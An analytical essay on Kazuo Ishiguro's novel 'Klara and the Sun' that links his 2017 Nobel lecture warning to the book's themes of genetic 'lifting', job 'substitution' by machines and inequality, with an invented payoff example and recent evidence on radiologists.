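# Kazuo Ishiguro's "Klara and the Sun": Lifting, Substitution and Inequality

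## The Nobel lecture's warning and the world of the novel

*Klara and the Sun* (2021) is the eighth novel by the British writer Kazuo Ishiguro. It is set in the United States in the near future. Some parents have their children "lifted", the novel's word for gene editing that raises a child's intellectual ability at a risk of serious illness or death. Employers have "substituted" many workers, including highly skilled ones, by replacing them with machines. The narrator, Klara, is an Artificial Friend, or AF, a humanoid robot that shops sell as a companion for teenagers. In his Nobel lecture in December 2017, Ishiguro had warned that gene editing, artificial intelligence and robotics might bring harsh new hierarchies and mass unemployment. The society of the novel has both, which raises the question of how much of its inequality comes from AI rather than from gene editing or parents' decisions.

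Ishiguro was born in Nagasaki and moved to England at five, when his father, an oceanographer, came to work for the British government. He won the Booker Prize in 1989 for *The Remains of the Day*, about an English butler who has given his best years to a Nazi sympathiser. In 2005 he published *Never Let Me Go*, about clones who exist to supply organs. He won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2017 for "novels of great emotional force", according to the citation as quoted in The Booker Prizes' *Monthly Spotlight*.

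### CRISPR and the "savage" meritocracy

Ishiguro says his worry began with gene editing, and CRISPR in particular. Scientists can program CRISPR to find and cut a chosen stretch of DNA, so that they can disable, repair or replace a gene. Breeders have shaped dogs and wheat by selection for centuries, but the Francis Crick Institute's *cut paste exhibition text* explains that genome editing allows faster changes and a wider range of them.

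Ishiguro told WIRED in 2021 that he first heard of CRISPR when his literary agent sent him a clipping about the work of Jennifer Doudna, one of the scientists who developed it. He thought at once that it would make meritocracy "something quite savage". A meritocracy gives positions and rewards to those judged most able, and most people use the word as praise. Ishiguro, who was 66, attributed his reaction to his age. He said that for his generation, much of what had happened in the world came down to struggles against unjust hierarchies, such as class systems, colonial rule and castes based on skin colour.

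He did not explain how a laboratory technique connects with that history, but the connection can be inferred. Colonial and racial hierarchies relied on false claims that some people were born with more ability than others, and opponents could attack them by disproving those claims. If parents could obtain extra ability for only some children, such a claim might become true. A society that already believed in rewarding ability would then struggle to explain what was wrong with the result.

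Ishiguro gave the WIRED interview after the lecture, which also uses the word "savage", so he may have added the adjective to his memory of the clipping. He certainly had the worry itself a year before the lecture. In December 2016 he spoke to Hannah Devlin of the *Guardian*, around the time that the Science Museum in London was opening a mathematics gallery that included his father's machine for predicting storm surges. Futurism's *Soon, We Will Be Able to Create Humans Who Are Superior*, a short report of his views, lists three fields that he expected to transform life over the next few decades: gene editing, robotics and AI. It then describes a society divided between people whose engineered genes make them healthier, smarter and stronger, and people with the genes they got by chance. Futurism mixes his opinions with its own commentary, including a comparison with the film *Gattaca*, so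 some of the detail may not be his, but the basic fear of a genetic elite is.

He also complained that expertise in AI and robotics was moving out of universities and government laboratories and into the hands of "the Silicon Valley masters of the universe", while the public took only a passing interest. He made nearly the same complaint about gene editing in the 2021 interview with WIRED. He said the benefits of CRISPR could arrive very quickly because it is accurate, relatively cheap and relatively easy to use. Doctors had already used it to cure some patients of sickle cell disease, and he saw enormous possibilities in medicine and food production. But a cheap and easy technique is also hard to regulate, especially when much of the energy behind it comes from private companies. He found it odd that people liked to talk about AI but seemed much less aware of CRISPR.

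Ishiguro told WIRED that the subject both excited and troubled him, so his warning does not make him an opponent of the science. He met Doudna at a conference in London in 2017, the year of the lecture.

### The passage in the lecture

In *My Twentieth Century Evening*, Ishiguro (2017) talks mostly about how he became a writer, including his time in a rented room in Norfolk, a few days spent reading Proust in bed, and a Tom Waits song that led him to change the ending of *The Remains of the Day*. He turns to technology near the end, in a two-sentence paragraph that follows a discussion of politics.

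Ishiguro told his audience he had recently realised that he had been living for some years "in a bubble". His world of ironic, liberal-minded people was much smaller than he had imagined, and he had failed to notice the frustration and anxiety of many people around him. The political events of 2016 in Europe and America forced him to see that the advance of liberal values, which he had taken for granted since childhood, might have been an illusion. He called the period since the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 one of complacency and lost opportunities. Enormous inequalities of wealth and opportunity "have been allowed to grow", he said, both between and within nations. He singled out the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the years of austerity that governments imposed after the 2008 crash. He ended this part of the lecture by describing rich democracies splitting into rival camps that compete bitterly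 for resources or power.

Every cause in that account is a political decision or a failure to make one. By the time the lecture turns to CRISPR and AI, it has already described a world that is unequal and in which people are quarrelling over what there is to share.

In the key sentence, Ishiguro makes three claims about gene editing, AI and robotics together. One is that they "will bring us amazing, life-saving benefits". This is the only claim of the three that he doesn't hedge, as he says the harms "may" come. Listeners who remember the lecture as a dark prophecy tend to forget the promised benefits.

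He then said that the same technologies may create "savage meritocracies that resemble apartheid". Under apartheid, the South African state separated people by race in law and gave each group different schools, jobs and places to live. A meritocracy is supposed to ignore birth and look only at ability, so it can resemble apartheid only if ability itself depends on something the child did not choose and cannot later change, such as whether a parent had the child's genes edited. The comparison is therefore more exact than it sounds, although Ishiguro did not explain it.

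Ishiguro's remaining claim concerns "massive unemployment", which he said would extend to "the current professional elites". Earlier waves of automation had mostly affected manual and clerical workers, while his audience in Stockholm was more likely to consist of academics, publishers and diplomats. The word "current" also allows for a different elite to replace the existing one.

The sentence doesn't tie either harm to a particular technology, but Ishiguro's interviews do. He connected the savage meritocracy with CRISPR when he spoke to WIRED, and he raised the subject of jobs when the conversation turned to AI. If this round of automation does not create new jobs to replace the old ones, he said, societies will have to rethink the centuries-old arrangement in which people contribute to some larger enterprise and live on the pay. He thought the problem went beyond money to "prestige and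 a sense of self-respect", because people seem to need to contribute and seem to think badly of those who don't. In *'Klara and the Sun,' Kazuo Ishiguro's new novel* (2021), from the German broadcaster DW, he said that he was not "terribly frightened" of AI but that it would seriously challenge a society in which people feed their families by having jobs. The lecture is therefore most naturally read as warning that gene editing could produce the hierarchy and AI the unemployment.

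Ishiguro did not explain in the lecture how either the meritocracies or the mass unemployment would come about. He did not say who would have access to gene editing, or why professionals who lost their work would fail to find other work. He gave no date, saying only that the challenges lay around the corner and then asking whether "we" had already turned it. Nor did he say how the two harms would fit together. They do not fit together easily, because mass unemployment takes away the good positions that a meritocracy hands out.

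A few paragraphs later he said, "So I am optimistic." The line follows his praise for younger writers and for adventurous work in cinema, television and theatre, and it expresses confidence in them rather than a forecast about technology. His 2021 interviews are a better guide to his views on technology. Stewart (2021), in *Kazuo Ishiguro on His New Novel 'Klara and the Sun'*, describes him as optimistic about the coming technological changes and quotes him as finding AI "alarming and exciting at the same time". He told WIRED that there was a lot to look forward to if people could rise to the challenge of using these tools well. He said he was more shaken about liberal democracy.

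### The novel's premise

*Klara and the Sun* was the first novel Ishiguro published after the lecture. In The Week's *Kazuo Ishiguro's Klara illuminates what meritocracy does to the soul*, the columnist Damon Linker quotes the lecture's sentence about savage meritocracies and describes the novel as a portrait of today's meritocracy in a more intense form. The resemblance is plain, but Ishiguro told Stewart that he first planned the book as an illustrated story for children of five or six, with Klara as a doll or a small animal, until his daughter Naomi warned him that it would traumatise them. Much of that story survives in the novel, which focuses on a household and a sick child.

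The novel's background connects two harms that the lecture had presented separately. Machines have made good jobs rare. As Linker explains, a young person must go to college to have a chance at one, and colleges admit almost nobody who is unlifted. The scarcity of work makes falling behind more harmful, so parents accept a medical risk that they might otherwise refuse.

The story begins in a shop, where Klara stands on display with other AFs. Josie, a thin and fragile girl of fourteen, chooses her, and Klara goes to live in the countryside with Josie and her mother, Chrissie. Being lifted has made Josie gravely ill. Her father, Paul, is an engineer who has lost his job to a machine. The nearest neighbours are Josie's childhood friend Rick, who is clever but unlifted, and his mother, Helen.

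An artist is secretly building a robot body in Josie's likeness, and if Josie dies, Chrissie wants Klara to inhabit it and carry on as her daughter. Klara hopes to save Josie instead. She runs on solar power, thinks of the Sun as a living being, and believes he can cure Josie in return for a service. With Paul's help, she gives up some of the fluid in her head to wreck a machine whose pollution blocks the sunlight. Josie recovers and later leaves for college. She and Rick drift apart, and Klara ends up in a yard for scrapped AFs, content with her memories.

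### What Klara can and cannot tell the reader

Klara narrates the whole book, and she starts out knowing almost nothing of the world beyond the shop. Ishiguro told Stewart that many of his effects come from the way a narrator experiences the world, "framed within the limitations of their perspective". Klara reports what she sees and overhears. She is very observant, but her explanations are often wrong, so a reader will believe her observations and supply different explanations. From the shop window she notices that a beggar and his dog have lain still all day, and she concludes that they have died. When she finds them alive the next morning, she concludes that the Sun has revived them.

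The reader has to treat the whole society this way. Klara does not explain its laws or history because she does not know them, and people seldom tell a robot what they all take for granted, though they sometimes reveal it inadvertently. A neighbour, unsure how to receive Klara, asks whether she is a guest, "Or do I treat you like a vacuum cleaner?", which shows how little standing an AF has. Linker points out that Klara narrates even the most unsettling parts of the story without judgment, so the reader can't rely on her tone for guidance either.

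As a result, careful readers disagree about what divides this society. WIRED's introduction to its interview describes a divide between enhanced humans, who rule, and an underclass of the unmodified and idle. The DW article draws the line between people who still seem useful and people who do not, either because machines have taken over their tasks or because they do not want to take part. Linker writes as though robots like Klara had taken the jobs, although he adds that AFs exist to keep the elite's children company. Stewart, more cautiously, says only that machines have "seemingly" made some jobs redundant. The novel has fragments that support both WIRED's account, in which genes decide who belongs to the elite, and DW's, in which the labour market does.

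In October 2026, the month Taika Waititi's film of the novel reached cinemas, Ishiguro discussed the book with the singer Dua Lipa for her book club. According to Service95's *Dua & Kazuo Ishiguro Discuss 'Klara And The Sun'* (2026), he had been less concerned with machines taking over than with the choices parents make to secure a better future for their children, and with what might be lost as a result.

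## Lifting: gene editing as the price of a good education

The New York Review of Books calls "lifted" a euphemism for the gene editing that has made Josie ill. *A eugenic attempt to create "upper class"* (Süt Güngör, 2022) quotes Vance, a college official who also avoids a plainer word. He calls the editing "AGE", which appears to stand for advanced genetic engineering.

Lifting takes a risk with a healthy child, whereas medical gene therapy, such as the CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, takes a risk with a patient who is already ill. Lifting also differs from embryo selection, in which parents using IVF choose among embryos without changing their genes. Josie must already have been born when her parents made the decision. According to the LitCharts study guide to *Klara and the Sun*, she appears in an old photograph with her elder sister, Sal, and her father opposed lifting her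 because Sal had already died.

Private tutoring is different again, since it takes some effort from the child and parents can stop it if it goes badly. Lifted children also have tutors, who teach them at home on a screen. Most of these tutors are not allowed to take unlifted pupils, so lifting is partly a way of getting a tutor.

Ishiguro is vague about how lifting works. The New Republic suggests that the method may be surgical but says he never satisfactorily explains it. Parents have it done at some point in childhood, at a price that some less wealthy families can't afford. The novel also leaves unclear how much cleverer lifting makes anyone. Josie, who has been lifted, gets good marks, but Rick, who hasn't, has built and programmed a flock of drones that look like birds.

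### Two mothers

Josie's illness comes and goes. She loses her breath on a short walk up a hill, and later she grows too weak to come down to breakfast. LitCharts notes that she also stops her lessons, so a procedure meant to get her into college prevents her from studying for it. One night she cries out for her mother and says that she doesn't want to die.

Josie tells Klara that Sal died of a different illness from her own. Several reviews, including *Ian Mond Reviews Klara and the Sun by Kazuo Ishiguro* and Biopolitical Times' *Book Review*, nevertheless attribute Sal's death to lifting. They are probably right, because lifting could cause more than one disease, and the family might well have told Josie something gentler than the truth when she was small.

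A quarrel between Chrissie and another mother, Pam, makes little sense otherwise. Pam asks whether Rick's parents decided not to go ahead: "Lose their nerve?" Chrissie falls silent. According to SparkNotes' *Summary*, Pam tries to make amends by saying that Josie will be grateful one day, and Chrissie asks whether Sal would be grateful now. Pam begins to cry, and the two women apologise and embrace.

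Pam's question implies that refusing lifting is cowardice. Rick turns this idea against Josie's mother in a game in which Josie draws figures and he writes their thoughts. He makes a figure who resembles Josie think that she can't run or swim "because my mother has Courage". Josie takes offence, and he stops visiting for a time.

Chrissie had more reason than most parents to fear lifting. Damon Linker, in The Week, compares what parents like her do to Russian roulette. The comparison fits the danger, but people lose nothing by refusing to play Russian roulette, whereas a child whose parents refuse lifting loses nearly every chance of higher education. When Josie seems to be dying, Chrissie angrily tells Rick that Josie was hungry for life and that she could not deny her the chance. She says Josie "played for high stakes", while Rick played for low ones and won something "small and mean".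 But the children's mothers made these choices, and as The New York Review of Books observes, the children have no say until it is too late.

Rick answers with a message from Josie to her mother. Josie says that if the decision were hers, she would do exactly what Chrissie did, and in the passage that LitCharts quotes, she adds that Chrissie will always be the best mother she could have had. The message is loving, but it is poor evidence that Chrissie chose well, because Josie sent it while very ill to a mother who blamed herself.

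Helen made the opposite choice and isn't at peace with it either. She refused lifting for Rick partly because of the medical risk, and Mond adds that she knew how this would affect his future. When Chrissie asks whether she regrets it, Helen says she does, even though she has seen what lifting did to Josie.

Helen's refusal complicates Süt Güngör's account, which equates lifted with rich and unlifted with poor. Money does matter. Helen's house is shabbier than Josie's, and Vance says that children miss out for reasons "economic or otherwise". But Helen refused partly because she feared for her son's health, and a richer woman could have felt the same fear. Süt Güngör also says that the state indirectly enforces lifting, but in the passages she quotes, colleges, tutors and other parents exert enough pressure without it.

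Ishiguro had imagined the opposite reaction in *Never Let Me Go*, where a scientist offers people children of superior intelligence and frightens the public so much that his work is banned. Open's *The Future of Love* remarks that the society of *Klara and the Sun* would have welcomed him. Parents there are also afraid, but many of them fear having a child who isn't lifted.

### Rick among the lifted

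Because lifted children study alone at home, their parents arrange "interaction meetings" where the children can practise getting along with people before college. Josie wants Rick at hers, and Chrissie agrees after hesitating.

The adults are polite to Rick's face and discuss him when he has left the room. One of them says that he seems so bright and that it is "such a shame" he missed out. Some girls decide that he must feel strange, offer him a chocolate and ask him about films, which only makes it plainer that he is a visitor. Somebody tells him that he shouldn't be there. Then a boy pins Klara's arms, and others want to throw her across the room to see whether she lands on her feet, as newer models do. Rick stops them by pointing out that the boy is carrying a "pet object", a kind of toy, and the boy backs off.

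The New York Review of Books finds it ironic that the unlifted boy behaves best at an event meant to teach lifted children to socialise. Brent Orrell, in The Bulwark, sees a wider pattern of people becoming less humane and less socially connected as they enhance their minds. The scene is weak evidence that gene editing is to blame. These teenagers have spent years in front of screens with hardly any company, which could make them awkward or cruel whatever their genes. Klara, who tends to be lenient, thinks they behave roughly because they fear loneliness.

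Rick accepts more of the verdict than he should. He tells Klara afterwards that the others have a point, because this was a meeting for lifted kids and he doesn't belong. Elsewhere he calls himself "an idiot kid". Even Josie, who expects to spend her life with him, tells him that his mother lacks "society". She explains that if you have it, people take you seriously when you walk into a shop or get into a taxi.

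### The one college that might take him

Atlas Brookings, the only good college that still accepts unlifted applicants, gives them about 2% of its places. Helen calls the competition for these places "savage", a word Ishiguro had used to describe meritocracies in his Nobel lecture.

Rick starts behind even in this competition. Helen explains to Klara that screen tutors either belong to an organisation called TWE, which forbids its members to teach unlifted students, or charge fees she can't afford. She asks Klara to help him study instead. Rick is also reluctant to leave his mother, who is unwell and apparently drinks, and he tries only because of Josie's influence. LitCharts attributes his trouble less to his aptitude than to Helen's inability to secure the right credentials for him. This places too little blame on the colleges, because a lifted child with an unreliable mother could still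 hire a tutor from TWE and apply almost anywhere.

Helen's "secret weapon" is Vance, a former lover who chairs the committee that controls scholarships at Atlas Brookings. She has not been in touch with him for 27 years. They meet in a restaurant in the city, where Rick shows Vance a notebook of drone designs. According to LitCharts, Vance asks whether the drones could carry out surveillance and whether that raises ethical problems. Rick's reply that regulators should decide pleases Vance, and for a while the meeting goes like a successful job interview.

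Vance then explains that the college receives far more unlifted applicants than it can take, and that once it has weeded out the hopeless ones, "it becomes a lottery". Rick has said that he wants help only if he deserves a place, so Vance asks why he has come if he doesn't want favouritism. Helen breaks in to say that they are asking for favouritism, while Rick tries to object. Vance goes over the ways Helen humiliated him years ago. He tells Rick that he likes him and his drawings, but leaves without promising anything.

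WWURA's *Klara and the Sun* brings up the affluent parents who cheat and bribe to get their children into elite colleges today. Helen is somewhat like them, because she declined one unfair advantage for her son and then looked for another. It is hard to blame her, since applying honestly would leave his admission to a lottery.

Rick never goes to college, and it isn't clear whether Atlas Brookings turned him down. LitCharts says in its summary that he lost interest, but in its commentary that he was not accepted. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Klara and the Sun Quotes*, he tells Klara that it "couldn't have worked out" for him to compete with "all those lifted kids", and that he has plans of his own. He could have said this whether or not he had been rejected.

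Rick's plans are just as uncertain. He buys a used car and sees less of Josie, and on the day she leaves he is miles away with his drones and some new friends. LitCharts takes the car as a sign that he will do manual work. The New York Review of Books says he joins a radical community of underground hackers. Either way, he doesn't sound defeated when he talks to Klara, so Chrissie's forecast of "small and mean" may have been too harsh.

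### Helen's argument

Before the meeting with Vance, Helen tells Paul that she is not angry about "the way we've become". She thinks that if one child has more ability than another, it is right for the brighter one to get the opportunities and the responsibilities. But she refuses to accept a world so cruel that Rick, who was never lifted, can't have a decent life. Her argument also depends on the premise that a young person who can't go to college has almost no prospect of a decent life, which she doesn't state because everyone around her takes it for granted.

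So Helen objects to how far the children at the bottom fall, not to ranking children by ability. A society could meet her demand without changing any admissions decisions if it gave people who never went to college secure and respected lives. She also makes a separate claim, that Rick can "still go far". This rests on his talent, so it doesn't apply to an unlifted child of ordinary ability, who needs a decent life just as much.

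Many readers will feel that she concedes too much at the start, because lifted children owe some of their ability to a purchase, and a system that rewards purchases is not rewarding merit. But hardly anyone earns the sources of their ability. Children do nothing to deserve the genes they get by chance, a house full of books, or a mother who can arrange a tutor. If an unearned origin disqualified an ability, nobody would deserve a college place. Patients also want a skilled surgeon, however the surgeon acquired the skill.

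This answers the complaint that lifted children haven't earned their ability, but not two narrower ones. First, some talented children happen to be born into poor families, and a market in talent favours families that can pay. The children of those families can then afford to lift the next generation. Second, when colleges reject unlifted applicants unseen, they are using lifting as a substitute for measuring ability. Anyone who believes in merit ought to agree with Paul, who says as he looks at Rick's designs, "Lifted or not, genuine ability has to get noticed."

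Helen's main claim doesn't depend on who wins this dispute. Even if the lifted children deserve every place they get, Rick still needs work, a home and some respect from the people he deals with. Other children's merits are no reason for him to go without these things.

Her argument concerns the people who lose, while Linker's essay in The Week focuses more on what the contest does to everyone's soul, including the winners'. He notes that Klara never gets angry at an insult and cares about her own interests only as far as they affect her duty to Josie. He contrasts her selflessness with the perfection the humans pursue at such risk. He asks whether it makes sense for a person, or a society, to strive so mercilessly for achievement while leaving others behind like scrap.

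Linker raises these thoughts as questions, along with another about whether anyone is irreplaceable, and doesn't explain how they connect. Chrissie is one link between them. If a daughter's worth lay in her abilities, a machine with the same abilities could replace her. Chrissie comes close to acting on that idea when she asks Klara to become Josie, but she doubts all along that she could believe in the copy, which suggests that the contest hasn't entirely changed how she loves her child.

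Linker also calls the goal people strive for "illusory", which is less convincing. In the novel's society, a college place leads to work and standing, and Chrissie is not deluded in wanting these for Josie. She can see the harm the contest is doing to her family and still have a good reason to enter it.

### An illustration: 100 children and 10 places

A high rank among college applicants is a positional good, which means that its value depends on other people ranking lower. If every child improves by the same amount, nobody's rank changes. The following example is invented and does not come from the novel.

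In a hypothetical case, 100 equally able children compete for 10 college places. Colleges admit lifted children first, and draw lots if more than 10 of them apply. Lifting carries a 5% risk of serious illness. Each parent must decide whether to lift their child, but can't control what other parents do.

| | No other child has lifting | All the other children have it |
|---|---|---|
| **This child has lifting** | Certain place, 5% risk of illness | 10% chance of a place, 5% risk of illness |
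| **This child does not** | 10% chance of a place, no risk | No chance of a place, no risk |

Suppose that parents value a place at 100 points and a serious illness at minus 100. When nobody else chooses lifting, a parent who does can expect 95 points (100 for the place, less 5 for the risk), and a parent who doesn't can expect 10. When everyone else chooses it, the figures are 5 and 0. Lifting gives the higher expected score in both cases, and for every number in between, so all 100 parents choose it. Each can then expect 5 points, but could have expected 10 if nobody had chosen it. Ten children go to college, as before, and about five fall seriously ill.

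These parents take illness rather lightly. If they instead count it as a loss of 300 points, the risk amounts to an expected loss of 15 points, and not everyone will accept it. Once about 66 parents have chosen lifting, each of their children has roughly a 15% chance of a place, which is worth about 15 points, barely enough to offset the risk. The other 34 parents do better to refuse, and their children get no places. This version is closer to the novel because some families refuse although they are no poorer or less ambitious than the rest, and both groups of parents have something to regret.

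The example assumes that lifting only reorders the applicants. If lifted children grew up to cure diseases, everyone might gain, and those gains would have to be weighed against the illnesses lifting causes. The example also treats the value of a college place as fixed, while in the novel it rises as good jobs become scarce. But it explains why one parent's refusal accomplishes so little. Helen protected Rick's health without changing the competition for places. A rule against lifting, or an agreement among colleges to ignore it, would leave every family in the example better off. Paying for poor children to be lifted would make access fairer, but it would also bring more children into the competition and make more of them ill.

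### Enhancement outside the novel

No known procedure can do to a living child what lifting does. Sickle cell disease comes from a fault in a single gene, whereas intelligence reflects thousands of small genetic differences as well as upbringing and schooling. By 2025, however, companies in the United States were already offering to rank IVF patients' embryos by predicted intelligence, although such predictions are weak for any one embryo. Commentary on the novel from that year still treats enhancement mainly as a fear about the future. Ungureanu and Maleeva (2025), in *Bioengineering, AI Spirituality, and Environmental Crisis*, describe a new class of enhanced people as a classic theme of science fiction and a widespread anxiety, and IMS Magazine's *Humanity and the Price of Progress in Klara and the Sun* (2025) emphasises that technology in the book worsens existing class differences. Selecting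 an embryo would spare a child the kind of danger that made Helen refuse lifting, which would remove one of the few reasons for a parent in her position to refuse enhancement.

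## Substitution: skilled workers replaced by machines

On the way to a waterfall, Chrissie drives Klara past Kimball Refrigeration and mentions that Paul worked there until he was "substituted", or replaced by a machine. According to the study guide SuperSummary, this is the book's first reference to what has happened to professional workers. People who have lost their work to machines and don't expect to return to it are called "post-employed".

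In ordinary English, an employer substitutes a machine for an engineer. The novel's characters say instead that the engineer is "substituted", much as British football commentators say it of a player the manager takes off. A substituted player can't return in the same match, and although Ishiguro may not have been thinking of football, the word sounds just as final when Chrissie uses it.

Losing a job to a machine is more final than losing one in a recession. An engineer laid off in a recession has some reason to wait, because customers will eventually buy refrigerators again and manufacturers will hire engineers. Paul has no such reason, because machines now do his work and his old employer could sell more refrigerators than ever without him.

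Machines have also destroyed jobs many times without leaving whole populations idle. When a machine makes a product cheaper, customers spend what they save on more of it or on other things, and somebody has to produce what they buy. Displaced workers may suffer for years, but their children find work that didn't exist before. This only happens if people can still do some things better or more cheaply than machines. If machines can do the new work too, spending moves to new products without creating many jobs. Paul's society seems to have reached that point, at least for some professions, since it has a word for people who have stopped expecting work.

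### Who still has a job

Josie's household doesn't fit very well with the society described in World Literature Today's *Constituting the Human in a Dystopian World*, in which robots do most of the basic jobs. Chrissie employs a human housekeeper, Melania, and *Why would you play a game like that?* (Horton, 2022) quotes the opinion of the mothers in the novel that "the best housekeepers still come from Europe". Humans also manage shops, wait at tables and treat the sick, and office workers hurry past Klara's window in the second sentence of the book.

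Klara would make a poor housekeeper. She gets confused when somebody moves things around the house, and she once nearly falls over when water from the kitchen tap surprises her. Other machines may cope better. Still, a machine has taken an engineer's job while a housekeeper keeps hers. This fits the lecture's forecast of unemployment among professional elites better than it fits the usual picture of robots doing the chores.

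Ishiguro gives no unemployment rate. Damon Linker, in The Week, describes cities full of jobless people, but Orrell (2021), in *Making Machines, Remaking Ourselves*, counts Paul among "the growing thousands" whom technology has made redundant. Thousands would be a small number in a country the size of the United States.

It is also unclear why Chrissie kept her job. SuperSummary calls her an attorney, but The Christian Science Monitor's *'Klara and the Sun': Do androids dream of human emotions?* points out that readers never learn exactly what she does, or why AI hasn't replaced her as it replaced Paul. The Monitor calls Paul brilliant, and The New York Review of Books calls him talented. If machines had replaced only mediocre engineers, people could have seen substitution as another result of meritocracy. Paul's ability didn't protect his job, so it is a little odd that Chrissie risked Josie's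 life to make her more able, although Josie needs that extra ability to get into college.

### Paul's better life

When Paul comes to see Josie in the city, he brings her a small mirror that shows her face as other people see it, and says that a friend "in the community" made it. He and Chrissie soon argue about their careers. SuperSummary quotes his defence of his new life: "I think the substitutions were the best thing that happened to me."

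He is speaking to his former wife, who still has a job, so he has good reason to sound happier than he is. But the mirror is some evidence that he means it. The people he lives with still make ingenious objects, and he is proud enough of this one to give it to his daughter. He also still has the engineering skill that Kimball Refrigeration no longer needs, and Klara relies on it when he tells her that the fluid in her head can stop the polluting machine she wants to wreck.

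Paul, who lost his job to a machine, helps Klara wreck a polluting machine because she believes this will save Josie, though he doesn't understand why she wants it destroyed. His motive differs from that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, though he may remind readers of them. The air clears only briefly before Klara sees another, even bigger machine of the same kind.

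Paul's new life without work also takes him away from his daughter. LitCharts infers from his late entry into the story that he hasn't been a major presence in her life since he left. Chrissie has very little time for Josie too, because of her job, as World Literature Today observes. On the trip to the city, Chrissie offers to give up the job so that they can always be together, but Josie says she would rather keep Klara, her machine companion.

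Paul has to consider whether a machine could replace Josie as well. Capaldi, the artist making a robot copy of her, believes that Klara could truly continue Josie's life. Paul hates Capaldi, but tells Klara that part of him fears Capaldi is right and that nothing in Josie is too special to copy. Paul has more reason than most people to take the idea seriously, because he is an engineer who has seen a machine take over his own work. Ishiguro told American Libraries that the question "Can you replace somebody you love?" arises because people increasingly think data and algorithms can define a personality.

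### Guns and theatre seats

Helen attacks Paul's account of his new life while they wait in a sushi café to meet Vance, her former lover. She tells Paul that he and Vance might get along because both have "fascistic leanings". According to SparkNotes, Paul objects to her saying this in front of the children, but it emerges that he lives in a closed community that defends itself with guns, where everyone is white and used to belong to the professional elite. He tries to explain that it isn't as she thinks, and Helen partly apologises. He is still complaining about the word "fascistic" when they leave, and he says that her own area may not stay peaceful for long.

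Critics describe the group very differently. Open says only that many professionals who lost their jobs have banded together, and The New York Review of Books calls Paul's community survivalist. Orrell thinks Paul is being drawn into an increasingly radical and violent politics. Linker mentions neighbourhood fascist movements among the jobless. Horton sees the danger as coming from outside, because people who have lost their place in society must find a community to defend them or risk attack by fascist and racist factions.

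Paul's remark about Helen's area fits either view. It sounds like a warning from someone who has seen violence, but people preparing for violence also talk like that. The guns don't settle the matter either, since frightened people buy them too. The membership is harder to explain innocently. Machines presumably replaced engineers of every colour, so a community that simply took in the replaced would be about as mixed as the professions they came from. Either this one turns people away or some people don't ask to join because they expect to be unwelcome. It also seems to admit people by their former rank, so members who have lost their careers still live only among people who had similar ones.

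Outside the theatre, Vance is greeting Rick when a woman sees Klara and assumes that she is going in to watch the play. In the passage that Horton quotes, the woman says that the seats are "sought-after" and that machines shouldn't have them: "First they take the jobs. Then they take the seats at the theatre."

The woman is right that machines have taken jobs, but she wrongly blames Klara, who has no ticket and was built to keep a teenager company. Horton compares the woman's language with the right-wing press's portrayal of migrants as parasites and invaders. The resemblance is close, since both accuse newcomers of stealing jobs and then some other scarce thing. The woman may not be post-employed. She is at a theatre and cares about good seats, which suggests that anger about substitution has spread to people who can still afford an evening out.

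Horton also quotes a detail about poorer people in a building that houses "four hundred and twenty-three post-employed people", of whom eighty-six are children. These children, about a fifth of the total, are too young to have had a career. If they can be post-employed, the word has come to describe a kind of family as well as something that happened to a worker.

Official statistics would leave out most of this. The United States government generally counts people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work, so Paul, who is content without a job, wouldn't appear in the unemployment rate. The children in the building wouldn't either. A society could have thousands of post-employed people and a low unemployment rate. Even a count of lost jobs would leave out the guns, the separate communities and the quarrel over theatre seats.

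Machines are replaced too. Klara is moved to the back of the shop when newer AFs arrive, and she goes to the scrapyard once Josie has grown up. Horton connects her fate with the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's argument that economic progress inevitably produces "wasted humans", people the economy no longer needs. The comparison fits the people in the building better than it fits Paul, who was thrown out of one society but has found another that wants him.

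### Ishiguro on pay and self-respect

The New York Review of Books describes the novel as being about surplus populations, with "not enough resources or opportunities to go around". Opportunities are scarce in the novel, but resources may not be. An employer who gives an engineer's job to a machine presumably expects to get the work done better or more cheaply, so the country as a whole could be richer than before, though Paul has lost the job that gave him a claim to part of that wealth.

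Ishiguro's call to rethink pay, prestige and self-respect starts from the same problem, and it depends on this round of automation not bringing new jobs. He told WIRED that many people thought it wouldn't, but didn't predict this himself. He was less guarded with DW, speaking of a time "when we can't all have jobs anymore" and adding that AI systems would make many important decisions in people's lives. Making such decisions is a large part of what people pay doctors, lawyers and managers to do.

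Ishiguro treated the outcome more as a choice when he spoke to American Libraries. He said that if a society moves to a model in which only a small percentage of people need to work, it will have to rethink "how we value one another", and he expected this question to come up very soon. AI companies often say that people and machines will work as partners. Ishiguro told WIRED that he couldn't tell whether they believed this or were trying to calm the public, and he wondered whether the human partner would end up as "one night watchman in a stadium full of machines". He also considered his own profession, asking Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, over several conversations whether a program could write novels that would really move people.

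Money is, in principle, the easier half of his problem. A government with enough political support could tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone an income, but it can't give people self-respect in the same way. Ishiguro thinks the need to contribute is "hardwired" in human beings, partly because of how he feels when he isn't contributing. Between 1979 and 1982, with a break for a creative writing course, he worked for a London charity that supported homeless people, so he had probably known many people without jobs.

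Few retired people feel worthless or meet with contempt, even though they have no jobs. They can say that they have already done their share, though, which a substituted engineer of forty can't say so easily and a child in a post-employed family can't say at all. Stay-at-home parents are better evidence that people don't need jobs, because they contribute without a wage and nobody has to invent tasks to keep them busy. This suggests that people need to be useful to somebody, and that a job is only the most common way to be useful.

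Paul's community seems to have found another way. Its members make things for one another and, if he is telling the truth, are happier than they were. This gives some support to Ishiguro's hope that societies can rethink the link between work and self-respect. But Ishiguro meant contributing to "the larger community around us", and Paul's group has replaced that with a small community that excludes most people and is prepared to shoot at some of them.

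### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Radiologists are a good test of whether machines are replacing professionals, because they train for many years and spend much of their time recognising patterns in images, which computers do well. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years software would read scans better than they did. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025, found the profession thriving. American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, 4% more than the year before, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000. Reading scans is only part of the job, and hospitals tend to order more scans when each one is quicker to read. This fits an older pattern, in which automation creates demand for the workers it was supposed to replace.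 However, much of the software then in use looked for only one kind of problem at a time, so the figures are weak evidence of what more general systems will do.

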